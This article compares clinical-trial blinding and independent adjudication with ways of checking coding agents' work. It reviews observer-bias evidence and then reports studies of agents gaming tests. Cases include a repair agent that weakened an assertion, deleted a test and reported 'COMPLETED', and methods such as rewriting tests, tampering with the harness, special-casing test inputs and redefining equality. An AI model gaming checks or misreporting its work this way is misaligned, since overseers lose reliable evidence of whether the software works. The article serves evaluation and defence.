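# Blinding and independent adjudication in validating coding agent output

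## How clinical trials and coding projects check results

Blinding and independent adjudication, which both come from clinical trials, are ways to keep the people who did a piece of work from influencing how it is judged. Blinding means withholding information, usually which treatment a patient received, from anyone whose behaviour or judgement it could bias. In independent adjudication, a group that took no part in the treatment judges outcomes using written rules. Coding agents, which are AI models that read, write and run code over many steps to complete a software task, raise a similar problem because they can often read and edit the tests used to judge whether their work is acceptable.

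A Canadian trial of multiple sclerosis treatments shows how knowing a patient's treatment can bias an examiner's scores. The trial compared two drug regimens with a placebo. Two neurologists examined every patient at each assessment, and only one knew which treatment the patient was on. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001) compared the two sets of scores. The unblinded neurologists recorded an apparent benefit at 6, 12 and 24 months for patients on weekly plasma exchange with oral cyclophosphamide and prednisone, but the blinded neurologists found none. Patients who had correctly guessed their treatment did no better or worse than those who had not, which suggests that the difference came from the examiners. Without the blinded scores, the trial would have reported a benefit that probably did not exist.

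The coding case comes from an automated system that tests the screens of a large business application. One agent writes tests, another runs them, and a third rewrites the ones that fail. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) reviewed 300 consecutive reports from this system. One test required a value to equal exactly 5. On the fourth repair attempt, the repair agent replaced that check with one that accepts almost anything except zero or a missing value, and the test passed although the underlying fault remained. In a different group of tests, the agent deleted a test that it had repeatedly failed to repair. The final report read "COMPLETED" and gave a 100 per cent pass rate for the remaining tests.

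This agent's job was to repair tests, so it was allowed to open the test files. It had no record of what the tests were for, and the only feedback it received was whether they passed. Test tampering means changing a test, or the way it runs, so that the work appears to pass.

### Four safeguards in a randomised trial

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to one of two or more treatments and then compares how they do. Chance assignment tends to balance the groups on everything that might affect recovery, including factors nobody thought to measure. Before the trial starts, the investigators write a protocol and a statistical analysis plan. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the standard guide to reporting trials, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask for a primary outcome that is fully defined in advance, including what is measured, how each patient's result enters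 the analysis, how the results are combined into a figure for the group, and when the measurement is taken. For example, investigators would need to specify "mean systolic pressure 12 weeks after randomisation, taken with a named device" rather than just "blood pressure".

All this can still go wrong, and trials use several safeguards that people outside the field tend to run together.

Before treatment begins, allocation concealment hides the next assignment from whoever enrols patients. *Concealment and Masking*, a chapter by Yu, Cook and Heagerty in an online textbook from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a clinician who believes that the new treatment is bad for older people. If this clinician can predict the next assignment, they can hold an older patient back until the control treatment comes up. The groups will then differ in age before treatment starts, an error called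 selection bias. A random list does not prevent this if the recruiter can read it, so trials keep the list with a pharmacy or a central computer, or seal each assignment in a numbered opaque envelope. In one trial that Hopewell and colleagues quote, the investigators lined the envelopes with aluminium foil to block strong light and filmed the seals.

Blinding of patients and the staff who treat them starts after assignment. Patients who know they are getting the new drug may report feeling better for that reason alone. Doctors who know may add other treatments or adjust the dose, which is called performance bias. SPIRIT's *Blinding (masking)*, a guide for people writing trial protocols, also describes attrition bias, where knowledge of the treatment influences the decision to withdraw a patient. The usual remedy is a placebo that looks and tastes like the drug. Although upcoming assignments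 can always be concealed, patients and staff can't always be blinded afterward. For example, patients can tell whether a blood sample was taken from the ear or the thumb.

Blinding outcome assessors protects a later step, when they decide whether a result counts as a success or a failure. Observer bias (also called detection or ascertainment bias) is systematic error in those decisions caused by what the assessor knows or expects. The Canadian neurologists are a textbook example. The risk is greatest for outcomes that leave room for judgement, such as pain and disability, and slight for outcomes such as death from any cause. Assessors can often be blinded even when patients and clinicians know the treatment. In a surgical trial, for example, an outside assessor can judge photographs of the lesion taken before and after the operation.

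In independent adjudication, the treating hospital sends its scans, notes or recordings to a committee, which decides whether each case meets the protocol's definition of an outcome such as stroke. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) gives two reasons for doing this. A single team with one standard should reduce the variation that arises when doctors at dozens of sites interpret the definition differently, and a blinded team should also reduce observer bias. These benefits are not guaranteed, since none of the stroke trials reviewed in the paper would have had a different result without a committee. The US Food and Drug Administration expects adjudication committees to be blind to treatment even in trials where nobody else is. Its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), also keeps them separate from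 data monitoring committees, which should not decide outcomes because they see unblinded results during a trial to advise whether it should continue.

Readers cannot tell from the phrase "double blind" which of these protections a trial had. Hopewell and colleagues recommend dropping the label and listing who was blinded. They cite a survey in which researchers from 200 trials described as double blind reported 18 different combinations of blinded groups.

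Trials combine safeguards because any one of them can fail. For example, *Study protocol for a multicentre, randomised, double-blinded, placebo-controlled, multi-arm, multi-stage, trial* describes a planned trial of two repurposed drugs for progressive multiple sclerosis. Only the pharmacists can see which treatment belongs to which patient code, and all the capsules look alike. One of the drugs has well-known side effects that a treating doctor may recognise, so independent raters score the patients' disability.

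### How developers check agent-written code

In a software project, the checks begin with a specification, which states what the software should do. The client or project owner normally writes it. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, each specification has four parts: the goal, an interface contract that fixes how the program starts and which files it must deliver, constraints on what the agent may edit or install, and the resources it may use.

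A test runs a piece of the code and compares the result with an expected value, a comparison called an assertion. For a function that decides whether a number is prime, one assertion might require the answer "true" for 7. A test suite is a collection of tests that covers only a sample of what the specification requires. A suite can also conflict with the specification. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, deliberately altered test suites so that, for instance, a test required 7 not to be prime. An agent can pass that test only by writing a program that violates its instructions.

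Tests can also be too weak to catch anything. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that handles incoming mail. When the researchers replaced the entire function with an instruction to return zero, the test still passed, because all three of its main assertions hold for a function that does nothing. Deliberately breaking code to see whether the tests fail is called mutation testing. Tests that use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a payment service, are informative only if the mocks behave like the originals.

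The scoring program runs the test suite and turns the results into a verdict. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, the scoring program for each step runs in a separate container (an isolated environment) on a copy of the agent's files. On most steps the agent earns 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. A trusted runner is a program of this kind that is outside the agent's control, runs original copies of the tests and records the result. Agents usually run tests themselves as they work, but those runs do not determine the verdict. In at least 43 of the 300 failed requests that *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined, the agent's own output had already named a test that the grader later marked as failed.

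The last check is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change and accepts it or sends it back. The reviewer may be a colleague or a language model, which is called an LLM judge in this role. Reviewers can notice problems that no test covers, but they also read the author's account of the work, which can mislead them. For example, an agent may leave every test untouched but argue that a failing test does not matter, or that the task meant something easier. Redefining the task or the test result so that the work counts as a success is called reinterpretation.

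Validation artifacts are anything that people use to judge the work, including tests, expected outputs, scoring scripts, specifications, logs and result files. Under a strict division of labour the agent would control none of them, but ordinary projects don't separate the roles so strictly. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23 per cent of commits (saved sets of changes) made by coding agents add or modify test files, against 13 per cent of other commits. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents full access to the tests because that is common in real software work.

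Most edits that agents make to test files may be proper. In the experiments of *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the tasks called for new tests. A narrower screen found 101 removed assertion lines, but no markers for skipping tests and no case where the agent's version passed while the original tests failed. Existing tests also need updating when a project changes its intended output, because their expected values become wrong. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes agents correctly updating three tests whose expected web-page text had changed.

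Both here and in the case of the test that required a 5, an agent changed a failing assertion until it passed. The edits alone do not show which agent was right. The difference is that the specification had changed in one project but, as far as the record shows, not in the other. A validator therefore needs a specification independent of the agent to tell whether an edit repaired a test or tampered with it.

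### Matching the roles

The two fields line up fairly well once the roles are side by side.

| Clinical trial | Coding project | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Task | Receives the work |
| Treating investigator | Coding agent | Does the work and knows what it did |
| Outcome assessor | Test, human reviewer or LLM judge | Decides whether one result is a success |
| Adjudication committee | Review panel | Decides contested or important cases by written rules |
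| Protocol and analysis plan | Acceptance criteria | Fix in advance what counts as success and how to add up the results |

The parallel in the top row is the weakest. The placebo effect depends on a patient's expectations, and a coding task has none, so blinding the "patient" has no purpose in software. Trials also compare groups, whereas a developer often has a single piece of code to accept or reject. The parallel with trials is closest when someone compares two agents, or an agent with human programmers.

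The second row looks hard to apply to coding agents, because nobody can hide from an agent what it has just written. Trials have the same problem with acupuncturists, dietitians and psychotherapists, who know what they deliver. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping such staff away from the outcome data instead, "to minimize any unintentional influence they might have on the outcomes". Their example is BackInAction, a trial of acupuncture for older adults with chronic low back pain. The acupuncturists and the patients knew the treatment, but the acupuncturists saw no outcome data. The investigators and the lead statistician saw neither treatment assignments nor outcomes until data collection was complete. Hopewell and colleagues quote a diet trial that took similar precautions. The staff who delivered the diets took no measurements, and nobody on the trial, including participants, saw the results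 while it ran.

The equivalent for a coding agent is a set of held-out tests that the agent never sees and that run only on the finished work. The agent still needs feedback while it works, just as a doctor needs to know how a patient is doing. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding every test lowered performance on ordinary, solvable tasks. A project can show the agent some tests and withhold others. It can also make the visible tests read-only, so that the agent cannot change the copy used for scoring.

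### Random and differential misclassification

Any assessor, human or automatic, will sometimes judge a failure to be a success (a false positive) or a success to be a failure (a false negative). The harm depends on whether these errors are equally common for each of the things being compared.

If they do, the misclassification is random, or non-differential. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients recover on a drug and 40 per cent on placebo. An assessor wrongly fails 5 per cent of the patients who recovered and wrongly passes 5 per cent of those who did not, at the same rates in both groups. The recorded recovery rates are then

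- drug: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59 per cent
- placebo: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 41 per cent

and a true gap of 20 points has become 18. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, give the general rule. With a false-positive rate φ and a false-negative rate θ,

observed difference = true difference × (1 − φ − θ).

If random misclassification produces false positive and false negative rates of 15 per cent each, a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 14 on average, while a true difference of zero still averages zero.

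Errors can be "random" in this sense even if most of them go in one direction. In a stroke trial described in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, a central assessor gave 7.2 per cent of patients a worse disability score than the committee did, and only 3.4 per cent a better one. The assessor was about equally harsh in both treatment groups, and the estimated treatment effect did not change.

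Differential misclassification means that errors are more common in one of the groups being compared than in the other. Say that two agents each solve 60 of 100 tasks. Agent A leaves the tests alone, but agent B rewrites them in 10 of its 40 failures, and the scoring program accepts the rewritten versions. Agent B now scores 70 to agent A's 60, and its entire lead consists of false positives. Running more tasks would not correct this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

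Godolphin and colleagues used simulation to estimate how much of each kind of error it takes to alter a trial's result. With data from five stroke trials, differential misclassification of roughly 2 to 6 per cent of participants was enough. In a simulated trial of 5,000 patients with a 20 per cent event rate, random error had to affect 64.9 per cent of events. Because that percentage is of events rather than participants, the two figures are not directly comparable. As a share of all patients, the random error was about 13 per cent (some 650 of 5,000), at least twice the share for differential misclassification.

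### Biased judgement and optimisation against a measure

Trial safeguards against observer bias assume that assessors make mistakes because of what they expect to see. *Outcome Assessment and Validation*, a chapter in an undated online textbook on trial design, attributes the bias to "the ordinary psychology of clinical judgment" rather than dishonesty. A doctor who knows that a patient is on the new drug is slightly more likely to see improvement, and these small errors add up over hundreds of patients. Blinding the doctor removes most of this bias, and the doctor does not then look for another way to make the drug look good.

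A coding agent's errors have a different origin. Developers train many agents by rewarding code that passes tests, and within a single task an agent typically edits the code and reruns the tests until they pass. Both processes select for whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the software. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to check is called reward hacking, and it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Test tampering is one form. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes another, in which agents had to write a software library. Agents that could run the scoring tests as they worked put what the tests checked for into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing.

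Removing one opportunity to skew a result does less with a coding agent than with a biased doctor. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, the agents could no longer rewrite them, but some still passed by writing code that recognised the test's inputs and returned the expected answer, or by redefining equality so that every comparison came out true.

Objective measures also give less protection in coding projects than in clinical trials. Trialists worry little about unblinded assessors when the outcome is death, because the assessors' expectations can't sway the result. An assertion that a value equals 5 is just as objective, but Lee's agent replaced it. A precise measure prevents biased judgement, but it gives no protection if the agent being tested can rewrite the measure or satisfy it by handling each tested input separately.

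*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that well-targeted checks can suppress reward hacking effectively, but concluded from the same experiments that no fixed scoring rule stays effective as agents become more capable. A blinding procedure that worked for one group of neurologists will probably work for the next, but a test suite that worked for last year's agent needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it for a stronger one.

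## How much unblinded assessors distort trial results

A single trial cannot show how large observer bias usually is, and the result of the Canadian multiple sclerosis trial, often cited in writing on blinding, may be unusual. Its unblinded neurologists saw a benefit from only one of the two experimental treatments, and not at every examination. Between 2012 and 2014, a group led by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen published three reviews of trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had scored the same outcome. The reviews found large biases on average, but a bigger study with a different design later found none.

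### The ratio of odds ratios

A binary outcome has two possible values, such as whether a wound has healed or not. The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A value below 1 means the treatment appears to help.

Suppose that a trial has 100 treated patients and 100 controls. Blinded assessors record failure in 50 of the treated patients and 60 of the controls. An unblinded assessor agrees with them about every control patient but calls five of the treated failures successes. The results are then

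- blinded odds ratio: (50 ÷ 50) ÷ (60 ÷ 40) = 0.67
- unblinded odds ratio: (45 ÷ 55) ÷ (60 ÷ 40) = 0.55
- ratio of odds ratios: 0.55 ÷ 0.67 = 0.82

A ratio of 1 would mean that both assessments gave the same treatment effect. Researchers usually describe 0.82 as an exaggeration of 18 per cent, meaning that the odds ratio is 18 per cent too low. The apparent benefit can grow by much more. Here the treatment appears to prevent 15 failures per 100 patients instead of 10, a 50 per cent increase. On a standard chi-squared test, the p-value is 0.16 for the blinded results, which most readers would call inconclusive, and 0.03 for the unblinded results, which many would report as a significant benefit.

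The assessors nevertheless agree on 195 of the 200 patients, or 97.5 per cent. This percentage doesn't show which group the disagreements fall in or which way they point. A careless but impartial assessor might call ten failures successes and ten successes failures in each group. This assessor would agree with the blinded ones on only 80 per cent of patients but still record 50 and 60 failures, so the ratio of odds ratios would be exactly 1. Likewise, a code reviewer could agree with the held-out tests on 97.5 per cent of submissions and still bias a comparison between two coding agents if every disagreement favoured the same one.

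### Trials with two sets of assessors

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a fracture had healed or how severe angina was. The pooled ratio of unblinded to blinded odds ratios was 0.64. If blinded assessors had found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would on average have found about 0.51.

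The unblinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded assessors with both groups, but especially with treated patients. They recorded 18 per cent fewer failures among the controls (563 against 686) and 35 per cent fewer in the treatment groups (421 against 649). This kind of error, which differs between groups, is called differential misclassification. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78 per cent of patients, but changing the verdict on a median of 2.5 patients per trial, or about 3 per cent, would have removed the bias. In the Canadian trial, changing the verdict on two of the 140 patients would have removed it.

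Some trials have a blinded assessor rescore a sample of patients to check the unblinded scores. This is likely to miss the distortion because so few patients are responsible for it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against such checks because they have too little statistical power.

The second review, published in 2013, covered measurement scales, such as illness severity scores. It expressed each treatment effect as an effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Across 16 trials with 2,854 patients, blinded assessors found an average effect size of 0.34 in favour of treatment, and unblinded assessors found one 0.23 larger. Unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the effect by 68 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 230 per cent).

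The interval is so wide partly because the blinded effect, which is the denominator, is uncertain. The percentage also depends heavily on how well the treatment works. An extra 0.23 would inflate a large effect of 0.8 by 29 per cent but more than double a small effect of 0.2. Consistent scoring did little to prevent bias. The trial with the greatest bias used a scale on which different assessors normally give very similar scores, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) of 0.87.

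*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) examined trials that measured the time until an event, such as a relapse or the healing of a fracture. These trials report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which the event occurs in the two groups. The 11 trials with usable data, which covered 1,969 patients, showed no clear bias when pooled. However, four of them compared a new oral form of a drug for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection, with the established intravenous form, and their unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous form, possibly because they trusted it more. In the other seven, which compared a new treatment with a placebo, no treatment or another standard control, unblinded assessors exaggerated the new treatment's benefit by 27 per cent.

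| Type of outcome | Trials pooled | Measure of bias | Estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 21 | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Measurement scale | 16 | Difference in effect size | −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06) |
| Time to event, all trials | 11 | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12) |
| Time to event, new treatment against standard control | 7 | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) |
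| Time to event, oral against intravenous drug | 4 | Ratio of hazard ratios | 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82) |

Values below 1, or below 0 for the measurement scales, mean that unblinded assessors rated the experimental treatment more favourably than blinded assessors did. The 27 per cent figure holds only if one separates the four retinitis trials from the others. Separating them seems reasonable, because averaging biases that run in opposite directions hides both.

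These estimates may not isolate the effect of blinding, because the two assessments in every trial in the binary review also differed in at least one other way. For example, a clinician might examine a patient's skin directly while the blinded assessors judged photographs, or the two assessments might take place at different times. These differences did not clearly affect the results, but the checks were imprecise. The bias was also smaller, at 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94), in the 12 trials with data on how closely the two sets of scores matched.

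An updated analysis from 2025 pooled binary and scale outcomes from 43 trials with 7,055 patients and found a ratio of odds ratios of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92). Some of the trials came from earlier research, so the analysis refines the older estimates more than it independently confirms them. Still, the average bias remained substantial with more trials included.

### MetaBLIND and comparisons between trials

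Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, instead compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not. Hróbjartsson was its senior author, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups.

The group selected 142 meta-analyses, each pooling trials on one medical question, that contained both blinded and unblinded trials. These covered 1,153 trials in all. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio from the unblinded trials by the odds ratio from the blinded ones, then averaged these ratios across the meta-analyses. For outcome assessors judging subjective outcomes, the average ratio across 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials was 1.01, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart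 of a confidence interval) from 0.86 to 1.18. That interval includes a modest average exaggeration of up to about 14 per cent but excludes the 36 per cent found in the 2012 review. Blinding patients or healthcare providers made no clear difference either, although some of those estimates were very imprecise.

The weakness of this design is confounding, which occurs when another difference between the trials affects the results and either hides an effect of blinding or is mistaken for one. Separate trials can differ in their treatments, hospitals and dropouts, all of which are the same when two assessors score the same patients.

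Comparing a blinded trial with an unblinded one could hide a real observer bias. Suppose a trial with blinded assessors makes sure patients take every dose of a drug, and finds an odds ratio of 0.60. In ordinary clinics, where patients skip doses, the drug's true odds ratio is only 0.75. A trial in those clinics uses unblinded assessors, whose bias lowers the odds ratio by 20 per cent, so it reports 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The ratio between the two trials' odds ratios is therefore 1, despite considerable observer bias in the second.

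Moustgaard and colleagues could not rule out something like this, but they thought confounding was more likely to exaggerate the importance of blinding, because trials that omit one safeguard tend to omit others. In their data, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data. Adjusting separately for each of these factors, trial size and patient blinding moved the estimate only to between 1.02 and 1.04. They could not adjust for several factors together.

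Misclassified trials could also have pushed the result towards 1. The group often had to infer who was blinded from phrases such as "double blind", and in the main analysis they counted trials with unclear reports as unblinded. They had planned to repeat the analysis using only trials that stated explicitly who was blinded, but too few meta-analyses qualified.

Blinding can fail even in a trial accurately reported as blinded. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?* (2024) mentions a related analysis of placebo-controlled antipsychotic trials in which only four had tested their blinding. In all four, side effects had revealed the treatment. If many "blinded" assessors can guess who received the drug, comparing them with openly unblinded assessors will understate the bias.

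The MetaBLIND result surprised its authors, who offered three possible explanations. Blinding may matter less on average than most researchers believe, comparisons between trials may be unreliable, or the estimates may have been too imprecise. They asked for the study to be repeated and recommended that trials keep using blinding where feasible in the meantime. They also accepted that the trials with two sets of assessors provide strong evidence of considerable bias "in specific settings", but could not say exactly what characterises those settings.

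The type of treatment may explain the difference. In the 2012 review, 15 of the 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure, but only one of the 46 meta-analyses in MetaBLIND's assessor analysis dealt with surgery. The 2025 update found a larger bias in trials of non-drug treatments, with a ratio of 0.62 (0.46 to 0.84). Investigators may also be more willing to pay for a second set of assessors when they already distrust the first. Both results could therefore be roughly right. Even if the average bias across medicine is near zero, an unblinded clinician's judgment of whether a procedure succeeded may still be unreliable.

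More recent comparisons between trials have not settled the matter. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared 858 trials in groups matched on other characteristics and found no effect of assessor blinding on estimates of harm, with a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07). The result was almost the same for subjective harms. Blinding healthcare providers did have an effect when the researchers left out trials with no harmful events, with a ratio of 0.68 (0.53 to 0.87). The assessor may have less influence on recorded side effects than the patients who report them and the doctors who ask about them.

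A broader overview, *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024), leans the other way. It surveyed 41 studies, 34 comparing separate trials and seven comparing within trials, and concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate effects for subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93).

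Agreement between overviews provides little independent support, because they reuse one another's data. For example, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) gives 0.64 for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, the figure from Hróbjartsson's 2012 review.

### Poor allocation concealment

Poor allocation concealment lets selection bias into a trial before treatment starts. *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), by Kenneth Schulz and colleagues, measured the effect in 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses in pregnancy and childbirth. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 41 per cent compared with adequately concealed trials, and trials that described their method too vaguely to judge exaggerated them by 30 per cent. Trials that were not double blind exaggerated them by 17 per cent.

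Later estimates are much smaller. Page and colleagues combined seven studies, one of which includes the 1995 data, and found a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97) for inadequate or unclear concealment. Wang and colleagues estimated the ratio at 0.92 (0.88 to 0.97), with moderate certainty. In the trials that MetaBLIND used to study outcome assessors, the ratio was 0.88 (0.76 to 1.02). An exaggeration of around 10 per cent is therefore a better guide than Schulz's 41 per cent, although that figure was for clearly inadequate concealment alone.

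Even the smaller figure may partly reflect other faults. Poor concealment changes which patients enter each group, so it should distort death rates about as much as pain scores. Yet a combined analysis of 146 meta-analyses, published in 2008, found a ratio of 0.69 (0.59 to 0.82) for subjective outcomes and little evidence of bias for objective ones. Moustgaard and colleagues consider this kind of pattern unexpected and a reason to check such studies for confounding. A plausible explanation is that trials with poor concealment also tend to have unblinded assessors, whose expectations can affect a pain score but not a death. Although researchers can score the same patient twice, they cannot enrol that patient twice under different procedures, so they have no easy way to separate the effect of poor concealment from that of unblinded assessment.

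Someone comparing two coding agents can avoid this problem by giving every task to both agents, whereas trials can rarely give every patient both treatments.

### When the bias is likely to be larger

Observer bias occurs only when an outcome leaves room for judgement and the assessor favours one result. The evidence that judgement matters is reasonable but not conclusive. In the 2012 review, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.55 (0.32 to 0.95) for clearly subjective outcomes, such as a doctor's overall impression of improvement, and 0.93 (0.56 to 1.54) for moderately subjective ones. The review of measurement scales found a similar difference, but only three of its trials had moderately subjective outcomes. The 2008 analysis found that lack of blinding exaggerated effects for subjective outcomes but not for objective ones.

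Formal tests have not shown that bias increases with the subjectivity of the outcome. For their 2012 review, Hróbjartsson and colleagues had two reviewers score each outcome for subjectivity from 1 to 5, after blanking out the parts of the trial reports that compared blinded with unblinded results. The scores did not significantly predict the size of the bias (p = 0.27), nor did they in the 2013 review or the 2025 update. The 2012 review had little chance of detecting a trend because it contained no clearly objective outcomes. MetaBLIND had a wider spread of outcomes and still found no gradient. Its ratios were 0.94 for outcomes with low subjectivity, 1.05 for moderate and 1.10 for high, all with intervals that included 1.

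An assessor with a stake in the result should be more biased than a neutral one, but nobody has measured this well. The same reviewers scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough proxy for wanting the treatment to succeed, and found no association with bias (p = 0.60). Involvement may be a poor proxy, since a doctor can work on a trial without caring which treatment does better. The 2025 update found a larger bias in industry-funded trials, with a ratio of 0.57 (0.37 to 0.88), but a trial's funding source is weak evidence of what its individual assessors wanted.

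The retinitis trials are probably the best evidence that assessors' expectations affect their judgments, because the bias changed direction when the experimental treatment was a pill and the control was an established infusion. They also show that an outsider could easily guess the direction of the bias wrongly. A conscientious assessor may even overcorrect and favour the control group.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their 36 per cent average to correct an unblinded result. The average probably mixes neutral assessors with strongly predisposed ones, whose bias would be larger than 36 per cent. The ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. They recommend considering that whole range, the type of outcome and any sign that the assessors had a preference.

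## How often coding agents tamper with or reinterpret their tests

Studies of coding agents mostly count how often an agent takes an improper route to a passing result, a simpler measure than the one in studies of observer bias, which is how far two assessments of the same patients differ. The rates vary widely. GPT-5 took an improper route on 76 per cent of tasks in one test and 2.9 per cent in another by the same researchers, so a rate means little without a description of what the agent had to do.

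### Kinds of tampering and reinterpretation

An agent can edit the tests or their expected outputs, interfere with the program that scores them, write code that works only for the tests it can see, or redefine the task so that unfinished work counts as finished. *The Verification Horizon* gives frequencies for the first three. Its researchers ran an automated review of attempts by Qwen-Turbo, a model in training, to fix bugs from real software projects. The review covered each attempt's full record, including commands, file edits and network access.

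| Behaviour | General meaning | Share of attempts (%) | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-oracle tampering | Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Interfering with the program that runs or scores the tests | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Visible-test overfitting | Fitting the code to the particular tests in view | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Shaping the change to suit the evaluator | 8.8 | 56.4 |
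| Repository-history mining | Searching the project's saved history for the answer | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Finding a copy of the finished solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| External fix lookup | Looking for the fix outside the project | 7.0 | 61.7 |

The top two rows are test tampering in the strict sense and together account for at most 12 per cent of attempts. Overfitting to visible tests was much more common, and it does not change the test files.

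The frequencies count all attempts in which the agent took a shortcut, whether or not they passed. Attempts in which the agent changed tests or expected outputs passed 47 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for all attempts. These passing attempts made up about 1.7 per cent of the total. The Qwen researchers had already closed several known loopholes, and they think this removed much of the advantage of tampering. It is also possible that agents tamper when a task is going badly, in which case those attempts would have had a low pass rate anyway. The figures are consistent with both explanations. Attempts in which the agent retrieved a finished solution were rarer than those involving most other shortcuts, but had the highest pass rate.

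Training makes a large difference to such rates. Across three benchmarks, a behaviour monitor flagged 37.8 per cent of attempts by a version of Qwen-Turbo trained without it, and 1.3 per cent of attempts by a version that lost reward whenever the monitor detected it looking for leaked answers. The same monitor was used for training and measurement, so some of the fall could be due to shortcuts that it misses. However, the share of tasks that the model solved without being flagged also rose, from 40 to 61 per cent.

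Redefining the task is harder to count, because someone has to compare the agent's account of its work with the original request. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model), lists "silently reinterpreting problems" and arguing around explicit constraints on narrow points of wording among the observed behaviours. The list doesn't give rates for either, and reinterpretation is probably the least well measured of the behaviours in this section.

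### ImpossibleBench

Counting violations normally requires someone to judge whether each passing solution is legitimate. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, avoids most of this work because any pass on its altered tests, such as the one that required 7 not to be prime, counts as a violation.

The tasks come from two established benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplies 103 short programming problems, and SWE-bench supplies 349 faults from real software projects, where a fix may involve several files. Each task has two variants. The one-off variant changes a single expected value in the tests, for example from 2 to 3. The conflicting variant keeps the original assertion and adds another that contradicts it.

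Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues then ran the altered tests on the project's real fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any alteration that either version passed. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off alterations and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. They did not check the short problems this way, for which they had no standard solutions.

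Agents in the main experiments had instructions to prioritize the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback on the tests they failed.

The ideal score is zero. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 per cent (3 of 103) of the one-off short problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent. All the models tested averaged 38 per cent on those tasks, compared with 33 per cent when they could submit only once. Repeated feedback therefore makes the problem somewhat worse, but most of it occurs even with a single submission. These models are all old now, and their rates are mainly of historical interest.

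Task size may explain part of the gap between 76 and 2.9 per cent, but the agents' access to tools also differed. On the SWE-bench tasks they had tools for working in multi-file projects, while on the short problems they had no tools and just submitted code. We can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

Models with similar violation rates broke the rules in different ways. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 classify the violations on conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79 per cent of their violations. GPT-5 and o3 also changed tests, but they sometimes wrote code that recognised particular tests, altered how comparisons worked, or kept count of earlier calls so that the same input could give different answers. Each of these four methods made up more than 14 per cent of their violations. Locking the test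 files would therefore stop most violations by the Claude models but leave GPT-5 and o3 with several other methods.

Some passes may not be violations. The instructions for real software tasks are often vague, and *The Verification Horizon* describes some that are only a few words long. If the specification never mentions a value, changing that value in a test may not contradict anything the agent can read. Running the altered test on the real fix shows that the test conflicts with what the project did, which is a weaker finding than a conflict with the specification.

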